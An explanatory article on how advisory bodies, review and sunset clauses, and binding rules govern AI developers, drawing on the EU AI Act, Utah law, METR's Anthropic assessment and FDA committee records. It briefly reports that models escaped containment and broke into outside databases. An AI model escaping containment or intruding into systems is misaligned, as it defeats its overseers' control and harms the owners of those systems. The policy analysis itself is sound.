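# Advisory Bodies, Periodic Reviews and Binding Rules in the Governance of AI

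## What are advisory bodies, review clauses and binding rules?

Governments can influence how companies build and release artificial intelligence by writing and enforcing requirements, or by setting up a process, such as appointing a council of experts, fixing a date to review a rule, or letting a permission lapse unless someone renews it. Most do some of both. The European Union's AI Act carries fines and has three advisory bodies. Utah has an AI law that expires in 2027. The United Nations has a scientific panel with no power over anyone. AI companies also publish their own policies on dangerous capabilities and revise them from time to time.

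Supporters of advisory bodies and periodic reviews see them as a way to learn before committing to a rule that may turn out wrong. Critics often see them as a *delaying tactic*, meaning a process that postpones a decision without producing anything that could change it, or whose findings nobody has to act on. The same council or review can be either, depending on its powers and on what people do with its results.

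### The six devices

An *advisory body* is a standing group that gives advice or reports but cannot itself impose a duty. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a clear example. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and they must produce a report every year for governments to discuss. *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

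A *binding rule* is a requirement that someone outside the regulated party can enforce. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has empowered the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand access to the most capable AI models. The unit that would evaluate those models had 36 staff just before the power took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). "Binding" refers to the enforcer's legal power, whether or not it has the staff to use that power often.

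A *review clause* requires a rule to be re-examined by a certain date, while the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. The AI Act contains several. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) has a smaller version. It set up a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which must report its findings and any legislation it recommends to a legislative committee before 30 November each year. Legislators are free to ignore the report, in which case the law stays the same.

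With a *sunset clause*, by contrast, the rule, body or permission ends on a set date unless someone renews it. The same AI act is due to end on 1 July 2027, according to the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025), a list of expiry dates for state laws. The original date was May 2025, as the law firm Davis Polk explained in *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025), but Utah postponed it in late March of that year through a single-purpose bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025).

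*Scheduled renegotiation* means a fixed date or cycle on which the parties to an agreement reopen its terms. It is most common in treaties, but Utah has something close to it. The state's AI office can sign an agreement that lets a company deploy an AI product despite a law that might hinder it, on conditions such as a cap on users or a set of safeguards. The first agreement lasts at most 12 months. The company may request a 12-month extension at least 30 days before the agreement expires, and the office may grant two extensions, for a maximum of three years. This differs from scheduled renegotiation because the two sides can change the terms when they extend the agreement but don't have to.

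A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The company can usually rewrite it, but outsiders sometimes dictate part of its contents. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI have to state in their frameworks who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who gives assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret that commitment.

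### How the devices combine

A government can combine advisory bodies, review clauses and binding rules. Utah's short law is binding, but it also has a sunset date, a yearly report and renewable agreements. The AI Act is binding too, and it includes dates for review.

Advisory bodies can also be closely involved in binding decisions. For example, the AI Act's scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, cannot give companies orders, but *Article 90* allows it to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel needs reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

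A simple majority of the panel can send the alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The alert must include reasons and facts. The Commission can then request documents from the company, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also designate the model as having systemic risk, which adds duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

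Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert from the panel, so it can also decide not to. The panel's second route has the same weakness, because a third of its members can agree to ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but the AI Office can refuse.

So far the panel's visible influence has taken a softer form than an alert. In autumn 2026 this advisory group contributed questions to information requests that the AI Office, a regulator with legal powers, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned incidents in which models from these two leading AI developers had escaped containment. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to address every such instance, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

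### Why AI sharpens the choice

Any government faces some tension between acting early and acting well, and three ideas explain why this tension is worse for a fast-moving technology. Each idea concerns a different obstacle, though writers on AI policy often confuse them.

The oldest is the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, firms, users and infrastructure depend on the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. The rest bears directly on advisory bodies and reviews.

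*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised favouring decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. He was mainly asking for flexible technologies, though people also use his advice to argue for flexible rules. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle, and he wanted societies to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. Frontier AI, with its giant data centres, has at least two of those four traits. Making rules easy to revise does little to make it easy to undo the building of a data centre or withdraw a product that millions of people rely on.

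He also thought that learning by trial and error requires "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto", in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote. Most advisory councils don't give their members that kind of power.

The *pacing problem* is that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation", as Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). It has more to do with institutions than with knowledge. Even a legislature that knew exactly what to do might take years to do it, leaving some problems under outdated rules and others under none. *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, by the legal scholar Frazier, gives the example of US rules that require the driver of a broken-down lorry to set out warning triangles on the road. A self-driving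 lorry has no driver, and regulators have yet to approve the obvious substitute, warning lights on the vehicle. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues that the pacing problem makes Collingridge's problem worse, because slow institutions have only a short time in which intervention is easy.

The Commission took almost a year to find experts for the EU's scientific panel, opening the call on 16 June 2025 and appointing them on 1 June 2026. How fast AI models improve is harder to measure. One measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of AI models into a single scale for comparing them over time.

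An index of test scores does not directly measure how useful or dangerous a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own workload. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though the six included the two models at the top of the index. This gap is part of the difficulty for regulators, who can see that models are changing quickly but can't be sure what the changes mean in practice.

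The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term *evidence dilemma* for the position this uncertainty puts policymakers in, where they must weigh AI's risks before much scientific evidence exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, was intended to help them through it. The most recent statement of the dilemma is in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that AI changes so fast that a premature response may entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. They see California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating more evidence. They also note that some risks went from hypothetical to documented within a year, as models found unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases.

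The UN panel put the same worry more bluntly in its preliminary report. According to the United Nations (2026) summary, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

The 2025 safety report describes two partial solutions to this problem. Some schemes trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. The two differ a great deal when there is little evidence, because the first lets a release go ahead until somebody finds a problem, while the second delays it until the developer has shown there isn't one.

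### The case for flexibility

The best argument for advisory bodies, reviews and expiry dates is that nobody knows how AI will develop. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) stresses that experts share no single forecast for AI up to 2030, and concludes that governments need arrangements that hold up across several possible futures. A detailed rule is written for one of them. If that future doesn't arrive, companies spend money on the wrong precautions and regulators assign their few experts to checking them, while the actual danger may lie elsewhere.

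Companies also know things that governments do not. Under the "trust but verify" approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined, developers therefore design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them for public bodies to check. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* favors even more flexibility. It defends "soft law", meaning codes, principles and standards that no one can directly enforce, as flawed but possibly better than every other form of governance.

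Frazier argues that legislators and the public will sometimes accept a sweeping power if they can see when it ends. He concedes that sponsors may win over opponents by promising an honest review, only for the politics to change, the evaluation to leave out something important, and the temporary law to become permanent.

### The case for enforcement

Competition is the main reason to doubt that flexible processes are enough. Suppose a developer wants to spend three more months testing a model. If its rivals do not wait, it loses customers and perhaps investors, and someone else releases an untested model anyway. A binding rule changes the developer's calculation by imposing the same delay on everyone it covers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which the EU warns that fierce competition is pushing powerful models out without sufficient safety testing.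 Decades earlier, Collingridge had similarly noticed that when rivals all race to perfect one version of a technology, they stop exploring alternatives and lose some of their capacity for self-criticism.

A rule treats companies equally only within its scope, and even there it can burden some much more than others. Frazier cites compliance costs for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, of about $16 million for a Fortune 500 company and $3 million for a medium-sized business. The smaller firm spends a far larger share of its budget.

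In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to escalate from information requests to evaluations, and then to fines and removal from the market. Their suspicion of relying on the best-informed party has some historical support. Genus and Stirling recount that in the 1930s, one leading authority's findings on environmental lead came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure.

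*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes the demand for more evidence before regulating AI. It argues that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped industries play down urgency and delay regulation in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. It proposes that the first AI rules should aim to produce the missing evidence, and lists 15 regulatory goals for doing so. This is probably the most useful reply to the case for flexibility, because it accepts that regulators lack evidence and still concludes that companies should have duties.

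Much of the remaining disagreement is about which mistakes are easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, although rules tend to last; Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early design choices to shape its handling of AI risk for years. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall one that the public has already downloaded or reverse a serious accident. Where such harm is plausible, waiting is riskier than the flexible side usually acknowledges, but that side has the stronger case when a software update can fix the mistake.

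### What it means to constrain a developer

An advisory body, review clause or binding rule *constrains* a developer if it causes the developer to train, release or safeguard a model differently than it otherwise would. Meetings, reports and new paperwork do not count as constraints by themselves.

Legal force is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to change what developers do. If every large developer already assigns the four risk-management roles that the EU code lists, requiring them to write those roles down does not change any model. A voluntary framework does constrain the company that wrote it if it leads the company to hold back a model it would otherwise have released. The effect of a review depends a good deal on which rule applies if nobody reaches a decision, and on how long it takes to change a rule in response to new evidence.

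It is hard to tell whether a rule changed a company's behavior, because nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic may well respond to the Commission's questions by reporting that they tightened their security after the containment failures. But both had strong reasons of their own to do so, and the change cannot be credited to a regulator's letter that arrives afterwards. Better evidence would be a change that follows a particular decision, that the company had resisted or had not planned, and that competitors not covered by the rule did not make.

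## What decides whether a scheduled review constrains anyone?

The *default outcome* is what applies to companies if a review deadlocks or runs out of time. It affects the result even when the parties agree, because each compares any proposal with what would happen without an agreement. Whether a review constrains anyone also depends on who decides, what starts the review, what information the reviewer can demand, and whether the decision-maker must act on the findings or explain a refusal.

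### The default outcome and the power to propose

The classic analysis of default outcomes concerns school budgets. In many US states in the 1970s, local officials proposed a budget that voters could only accept or reject. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled such votes with a proposer who wants the highest budget that voters will approve. In the model, voters compare the proposal only with the budget that follows a rejection, so the worse that fallback is for them, the larger the budget they will approve.

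The same reasoning applies to the strictness of an AI rule, scored in this example from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a ban). The legislature prefers 4 and likes a rule less the further it is from 4 in either direction. A committee that prefers 7 drafts the text, and the legislature can only accept or reject it.

If the existing rule stands at 4 and stays in force by default, nothing changes, because the legislature prefers 4 and will reject any alternative. If the rule instead lapses to 0 unless the legislature approves a new text, the legislature will accept anything up to 8, which is no further from 4 than 0 is. The committee proposes 7 and gets it. A committee that preferred 1 would get 1, because the legislature prefers even that weak rule to none.

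Defaults between 0 and 4 give the committee less room:

| Default outcome | What the legislature accepts | Result if the committee prefers 7 | Result if the committee prefers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | only 4 | 4 | 4 |

A sunset clause therefore strengthens whoever writes the proposal, whether that person wants a stricter rule or a weaker one. Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar lesson from a 1976 bill in Congress under which federal programmes would have needed reauthorisation at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to get rid of outdated programmes. Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could instead help agencies win bigger budgets for programmes that most legislators wanted to keep, since the alternative would be no programme at all. They thought this especially likely if the new reviews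 overloaded the committees that check budgets. They acknowledged that this argument went beyond their formal model.

Oregon later provided a test of the basic mechanism. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected the proposed budget often fell back to a very low level of spending, or to zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net made it much harder for officials to use the fallback as a threat. This is good evidence that defaults matter, although two of the three researchers had devised the theory, and a school budget is much simpler to vote on than an AI law.

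The committee's power also depends on whether legislators can amend its proposal. If they can do so freely, they will move it to 4 whatever the default. Most legislatures can amend bills, but when a law expires in a week and the calendar is full, members may in practice face a take-it-or-leave-it vote. They may also understand the old rule much better than the new text. Lupia (1992) built a version of the model for voters in that position, who are unsure what the proposer wants but may have a credible endorsement to go by. An independent advisory body could give legislators such an endorsement, which is one way advice without legal force can affect a binding rule.

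Keeping the old rule by default has a different weakness when technology changes. Suppose new evidence persuades the legislature that 6 is now the right level, while the rule remains at 4. A committee that prefers 1 can propose nothing, and the rule stays weaker than the legislature wants. A sunset clause would make the rule weaker still, because with a default of 0 the same committee could bring it down to 1. The remedy is to let somebody else propose a text if the committee doesn't.

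### Restrictions that expire and permissions that expire

When a restriction lapses, companies may do what it used to forbid, so its supporters have to assemble a majority again to renew it, while opponents only have to stall. When a permission lapses, the company must stop unless it wins a renewal, so delay hurts the company and gives it a reason to supply whatever evidence the regulator wants.

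On the same scale, when a permission expires, the default becomes 10, a total ban. A developer whose ideal rule is 1 would rather accept 7 than a ban, so a regulator that writes the conditions can insist on 7. But if the developer writes the conditions and a legislature that prefers 4 can only accept or reject them, the developer gets 1, because the legislature prefers 1 to a ban.

Aviation already has a permission that lapses. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the standard for software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft software. If a tool's operating environment changes, the tool stays approved only if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must requalify it, after an analysis of which parts of the earlier approval remain valid.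 Zietsman wants a similar presumption for the documents that tell AI systems how to behave, and promotes the paper's own framework for writing them. The aviation precedent is stronger than the case for that framework. Zietsman also notes that aviation's methods depend on software behaving predictably, which modern AI does not.

An expiring permission only works as a threat if people believe the government would let it expire. Critics of the 1976 budget bill objected to putting national defence and the federal courts back to zero while Congress reviewed them. A government would have similar trouble switching off an AI model that hospitals use every day. The threat is more believable early on, when few people depend on the product. Utah's agreements with AI companies have this advantage because they last 12 months and may cap the number of users.

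### Who decides, and what starts the review

A review can start on a fixed date or when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that calls for stated safeguards or decisions. Nobody can dispute that a date has arrived, but the review may fall just before an important change and leave regulators waiting years for the next one. A threshold follows events more closely, but somebody has to measure the model and declare that it has reached it.

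Anthropic's safety framework, which includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, shows how difficult that can be. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

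After an 11-week examination at Anthropic, METR, which tests AI models and assesses their risks, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. A threshold of two is well inside that range, so the measurements could not settle whether the speedup had reached it, and it became important who interpreted them.

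Under the framework, Anthropic decides whether a scheduled review constrains it. In early November 2026, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. A few days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had meanwhile agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but could not make Anthropic act on it.

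Combining fixed review dates with thresholds covers some of the gaps. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a reporting system for models that AI companies use internally, with a review at least once a year and a faster route for emergency changes. If a test showed that a model had passed a dangerous-capability threshold, controls would tighten immediately, without waiting for slower indicators. The fixed date would still matter when nobody wanted to admit that a model had passed the threshold. A US rule for medical devices already relies partly on thresholds. Zietsman describes how manufacturers of AI devices define in advance which changes an algorithm may undergo and which performance levels require them to resubmit it to the regulator.

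### What the reviewer sees, and who has to respond

METR had much better access than most outside reviewers get. Its team saw internal performance data, including data on unreleased models, and figures on staffing and computing power. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

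METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, so readers know that much of the evidence is missing. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts would be useful. A regulator with power to demand documents may be able to see more than METR did, but legislators and the public will learn little unless the regulator can also publish its findings.

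Mehta suggests weighting hours of testing by the tester's level of access when judging how thoroughly a model has been tested. An hour would count in full if the tester could examine the model's internals, but as a fifth of an hour if the tester could only send it questions. The weights are placeholders, and Mehta wants a pilot to calibrate them. The idea is still useful for checking reports that include thousands of hours of testing but no description of what the testers could see.

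Good information has little effect if the decision-maker can ignore it, as Utah's legislators and the European Commission can ignore the reports and alerts they receive. A duty to respond in public is a modest improvement. Mehta borrows it from banking, where international rules use the gap between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and its long-term trend as a reference point for how much extra capital banks should hold. Regulators must address that gap publicly, but they still make the final decision. In Mehta's system, officials would respond in the same way to an index of how fast AI capabilities are rising.

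A duty to explain creates a record that courts, journalists and later governments can examine, but the explanation can still be vague. Aviation rules distinguish between having evidence and having enough of it, and a duty to explain probably needs a similar standard, such as a list of findings the explanation must address.

Lawmakers can also remove much of the discretion by tying a measurement to a consequence. One of Mehta's measures multiplies the computing power behind a model by two factors between 0 and 1, the first for how independently the model can act and the second for how many systems and users it can affect. A high score would trigger controls such as network isolation, fewer tools or slower deployment. Officials would have less room to hesitate, but whoever set the factors would have a great deal of influence. For instance, a very capable model in complete isolation would score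 almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for the second factor. The system is still a proposal, and its first version would be voluntary.

### How old the evidence gets

Even a well-designed review can leave a rule based on old evidence. Suppose officials review a rule every T months, and each new version takes effect L months after they gather the evidence for it. L is the *review lag*. The evidence is L months old when the new version takes effect and L + T months old when the next version replaces it, so its average age while the rule is in force is L + T/2 months.

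Article 112 of the EU AI Act sets a four-year cycle for some of its evaluations, so T is 48 months. If we assume that the lag L is 18 months, the evidence is 42 months old on average and 66 months at most. For a report that appears every six months with a lag of one month, the evidence is 4 months old on average and 7 months at most.

AI progress gives a sense of what those ages mean. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it would succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The most recent of these trends gives the largest numbers:

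| Review schedule | Age of the evidence | Doublings at 89 days | Doublings at 131 days | Doublings at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 48 months, lag of 18 | 42 months (average) | 14 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Every 48 months, lag of 18 | 66 months (maximum) | 23 | 15 | 10 |
| Every 6 months, lag of 1 | 4 months (average) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Every 6 months, lag of 1 | 7 months (maximum) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

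Fourteen doublings would multiply the task length by about 16,000, but nobody has observed the 89-day rate for close to 42 months. The slowest rate in the table is a safer guide over long periods, and it still implies an increase of about 90 times. The horizon has already grown that much in less than three years. METR put it at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A rule based only on the first of those models would have been badly out of date by the time the second was released.

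The doubling times seem fairly reliable. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Doublings therefore indicate how outdated the evidence is, but not how much more dangerous the models have become.

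Measurement has also become harder. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research had also become harder to assess. Reviewers may therefore have more recent evidence but find it harder to interpret.

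More frequent reviews don't help much if the procedure stays slow. With an 18-month lag, even a review every six months would leave the evidence 21 months old on average. A one-month lag would be hard to achieve, because METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to run its standard evaluation of a single model, and its deeper study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. A capability threshold removes most of the wait for the next review date, but it still takes time to notice the crossing and change the rule.

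The comparison also makes the six-month report look better than it should, since the report can be quick partly because it doesn't have to bind anyone. Lawmaking takes longer partly because affected companies and members of the public get time to object. Some of the lag is just slowness, though, and a missed review is worse. If officials on the four-year cycle skip one review, the evidence behind the rule can be 114 months old.

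### Waiting to learn and waiting to avoid a decision

A regulator is sometimes right to wait. *Option value* is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. In an invented example, a regulator sees a 50% chance that a new AI product is dangerous. If it is, it will do harm worth 100 unless a rule prevents it. The rule costs companies 40, which they cannot recover after complying.

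Acting now prevents an expected 50 of harm at a cost of 40, for a net gain of 10. The regulator could instead wait for a one-year study that will settle the question, during which a dangerous product would do 10 of its 100 in harm. If the study finds danger, the rule then prevents the remaining 90 at a cost of 40, for a gain of 50. If it finds none, the regulator avoids a pointless rule. Waiting is better because its expected gain is 25, compared with 10 for acting now.

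Waiting is better than acting only if the harm stays small or reversible in the meantime. If a dangerous product would do more than 40 in irreversible harm during the year, the regulator should act at once. In this example, waiting is worth only 5 if the study has no chance of a clear result, and it is better than acting only if that chance is greater than one in four.

Option value can also favour restrictions, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. If a study is likely to show whether such a release is safe, a temporary limit keeps the choice open until the results are available.

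People wait strategically when they prefer the default outcome and use the review to prolong it. A company that profits from having no rule gains from every extra month, whatever the study finds. An official who fears blame for either decision also gains from delay.

Outsiders can see some differences between a delay meant for learning and a strategic one. People who want to learn can say in advance which findings would change their decision. They pay for the study, give the reviewer access to the relevant data, set a deadline that is short relative to the time harm would take to build up, and accept some protection in the meantime. People who are delaying strategically don't say how much evidence would be enough, or they raise the standard once someone has met it. They move deadlines after unwelcome results arrive. Calling for more evidence while opposing the tests and disclosures that would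 produce it is especially suspicious.

One objection is that nobody can observe motives. A sincere council may look like a stalling device because it is underfunded, and a company that wants delay can sponsor an excellent study. Anthropic's redactions are similarly ambiguous. The company described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable for anyone worried about an AI race, but it also suits a business protecting its secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

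This is a good reason to be careful with accusations, but even without knowing what anyone privately wants, outsiders can check whether a review's findings could change the decision. Legislators can also choose a default that makes stalling expensive. If a company asks for a year of study and agrees to limit deployment until the study ends, each month of delay costs it money, so it probably does want an answer. Outsiders can infer less from a refusal, because a year of lost sales could ruin a small firm that sincerely wants the study.

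## How often do advisory bodies change decisions?

The best record for checking whether advice changes decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States. Before deciding on a drug, the FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether its benefits outweigh its risks, but the vote is not binding. Both the votes and the decisions are public, so researchers can compare them across hundreds of cases, which nobody can yet do for AI.

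### The FDA's committees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA went against the committee 22% of the time. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) looked only at medicines, for which the FDA held 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's decisions matched 262 of the 298 votes compared, or 88%.

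That 88% is less impressive than it looks, because the FDA approves most of the new drugs it sends to a committee. It eventually approved 162 of the 207 in the comparison, so a committee that voted yes every time would have agreed with it in 78% of cases. Separating the votes for and against is more informative:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
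|---|---|---|
| For | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column leaves out votes that a later vote replaced. Among approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a vote in favour and 700 days after a vote against.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether the FDA is stricter than its advisers, probably mostly because they followed cases for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues, who followed each case for only a year, found that the FDA was stricter in three quarters of disagreements. Daval and colleagues, who followed cases for longer, found that it usually disagreed by approving a drug the committee had opposed. One year after the votes in the Daval study, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that committees supported and approved 8 that they opposed, so it was stricter in 73% of disagreements. In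 the following years, it approved more drugs of both kinds. Some had new evidence by then, so a late approval did not always mean that the FDA had overruled the committee.

None of this proves that the votes caused the decisions. Committee members and FDA staff study the same trial results, and a drug that plainly works will convince both. Daval and colleagues add that members may be good at predicting what the FDA would do, or that the FDA may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA writes the committee's questions and can bring in temporary members for a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. Their recommendations matched the FDA's decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could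 be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that the FDA doesn't choose members to get the decision it wants, since it also chooses the permanent members.

A committee's influence is easier to see when it disagrees with the applicant. In September 2021 Pfizer sought approval for a third dose of its Covid-19 vaccine for everyone aged 16 and over. The FDA's vaccine committee voted 16 to 2 against, then backed the extra dose for people over 65 or at high risk. The FDA authorised roughly what the committee had backed. The advice changed the decision for only two months, after which the FDA opened boosters to all adults without asking the committee again.

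A vote against a drug can also lead the company to do more work on it. Six drugs in Daval and colleagues' sample lost their first vote and won a second, and the FDA then approved all six. By contrast, the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 after a nearly unanimous vote against it. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote the 2023 study.

The FDA also has considerable freedom over when to consult its advisory committees. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% to 6% in about a decade. A legal duty to explain its decisions not to consult evidently did little to prevent the decline. Throughout that time, US law required the FDA either to refer a drug with a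 new active ingredient to a committee before approving it or to summarise its reasons for not doing so.

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the decline as a strategy in which the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. Daval and colleagues also mention more ordinary explanations, such as the cost of preparing meetings and disruption from the pandemic. Under either explanation, an agency can follow nearly all the advice it gets while asking for much less of it.

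### How research money gave a committee force

In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that autumn. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments, such as deliberately releasing organisms containing the combined DNA into the environment. They sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities.

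The NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants, because it was not a regulator and could not fine a laboratory. An institution that broke them risked losing federal research money. The committee only gave advice, and the NIH director made the decisions, but some experiments could not begin until the committee had reviewed them and the NIH had agreed. In practice, this requirement was binding on anyone with a grant.

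In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically modified cells without the university's approval. The NIH carried out its threat by withdrawing part of his funding and attaching conditions to future grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although many said they would follow them. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the guidelines to every laboratory in the city, regardless of funding.

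The guidelines became much looser as researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous one. A major revision took effect at the start of 1979, about two and a half years after the first version, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed prior approval. Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the relaxation went further than this evidence justified and owed a lot to pressure from biologists and a young biotechnology industry. In 1982, however, the committee decided to keep the guidelines compulsory for grant holders after two of its members proposed making them voluntary.

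The committee later reviewed trials of human gene therapy. In 1997 the NIH ended the committee's role in approving them, and in 2019 it ended the reviews altogether, renamed the committee and broadened its remit.

The committee's example shows that a government can tighten and loosen requirements fairly quickly without passing a new law each time, provided it controls something that researchers need. In AI, private investors pay for most of the leading models, so research grants would give a government little influence over developers, though public contracts might give it more.

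### Why governments appoint commissions

In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that scholars had relied too heavily on a few famous commissions, and she distinguished US presidential commissions by their purpose. Some build public support for a policy the president already wants, some bring officials information they lack, and others help rival factions reach a deal. Only the second kind is mainly about learning, but none of the three is simply a way to stall until the public loses interest, as people have long suspected of commissions.

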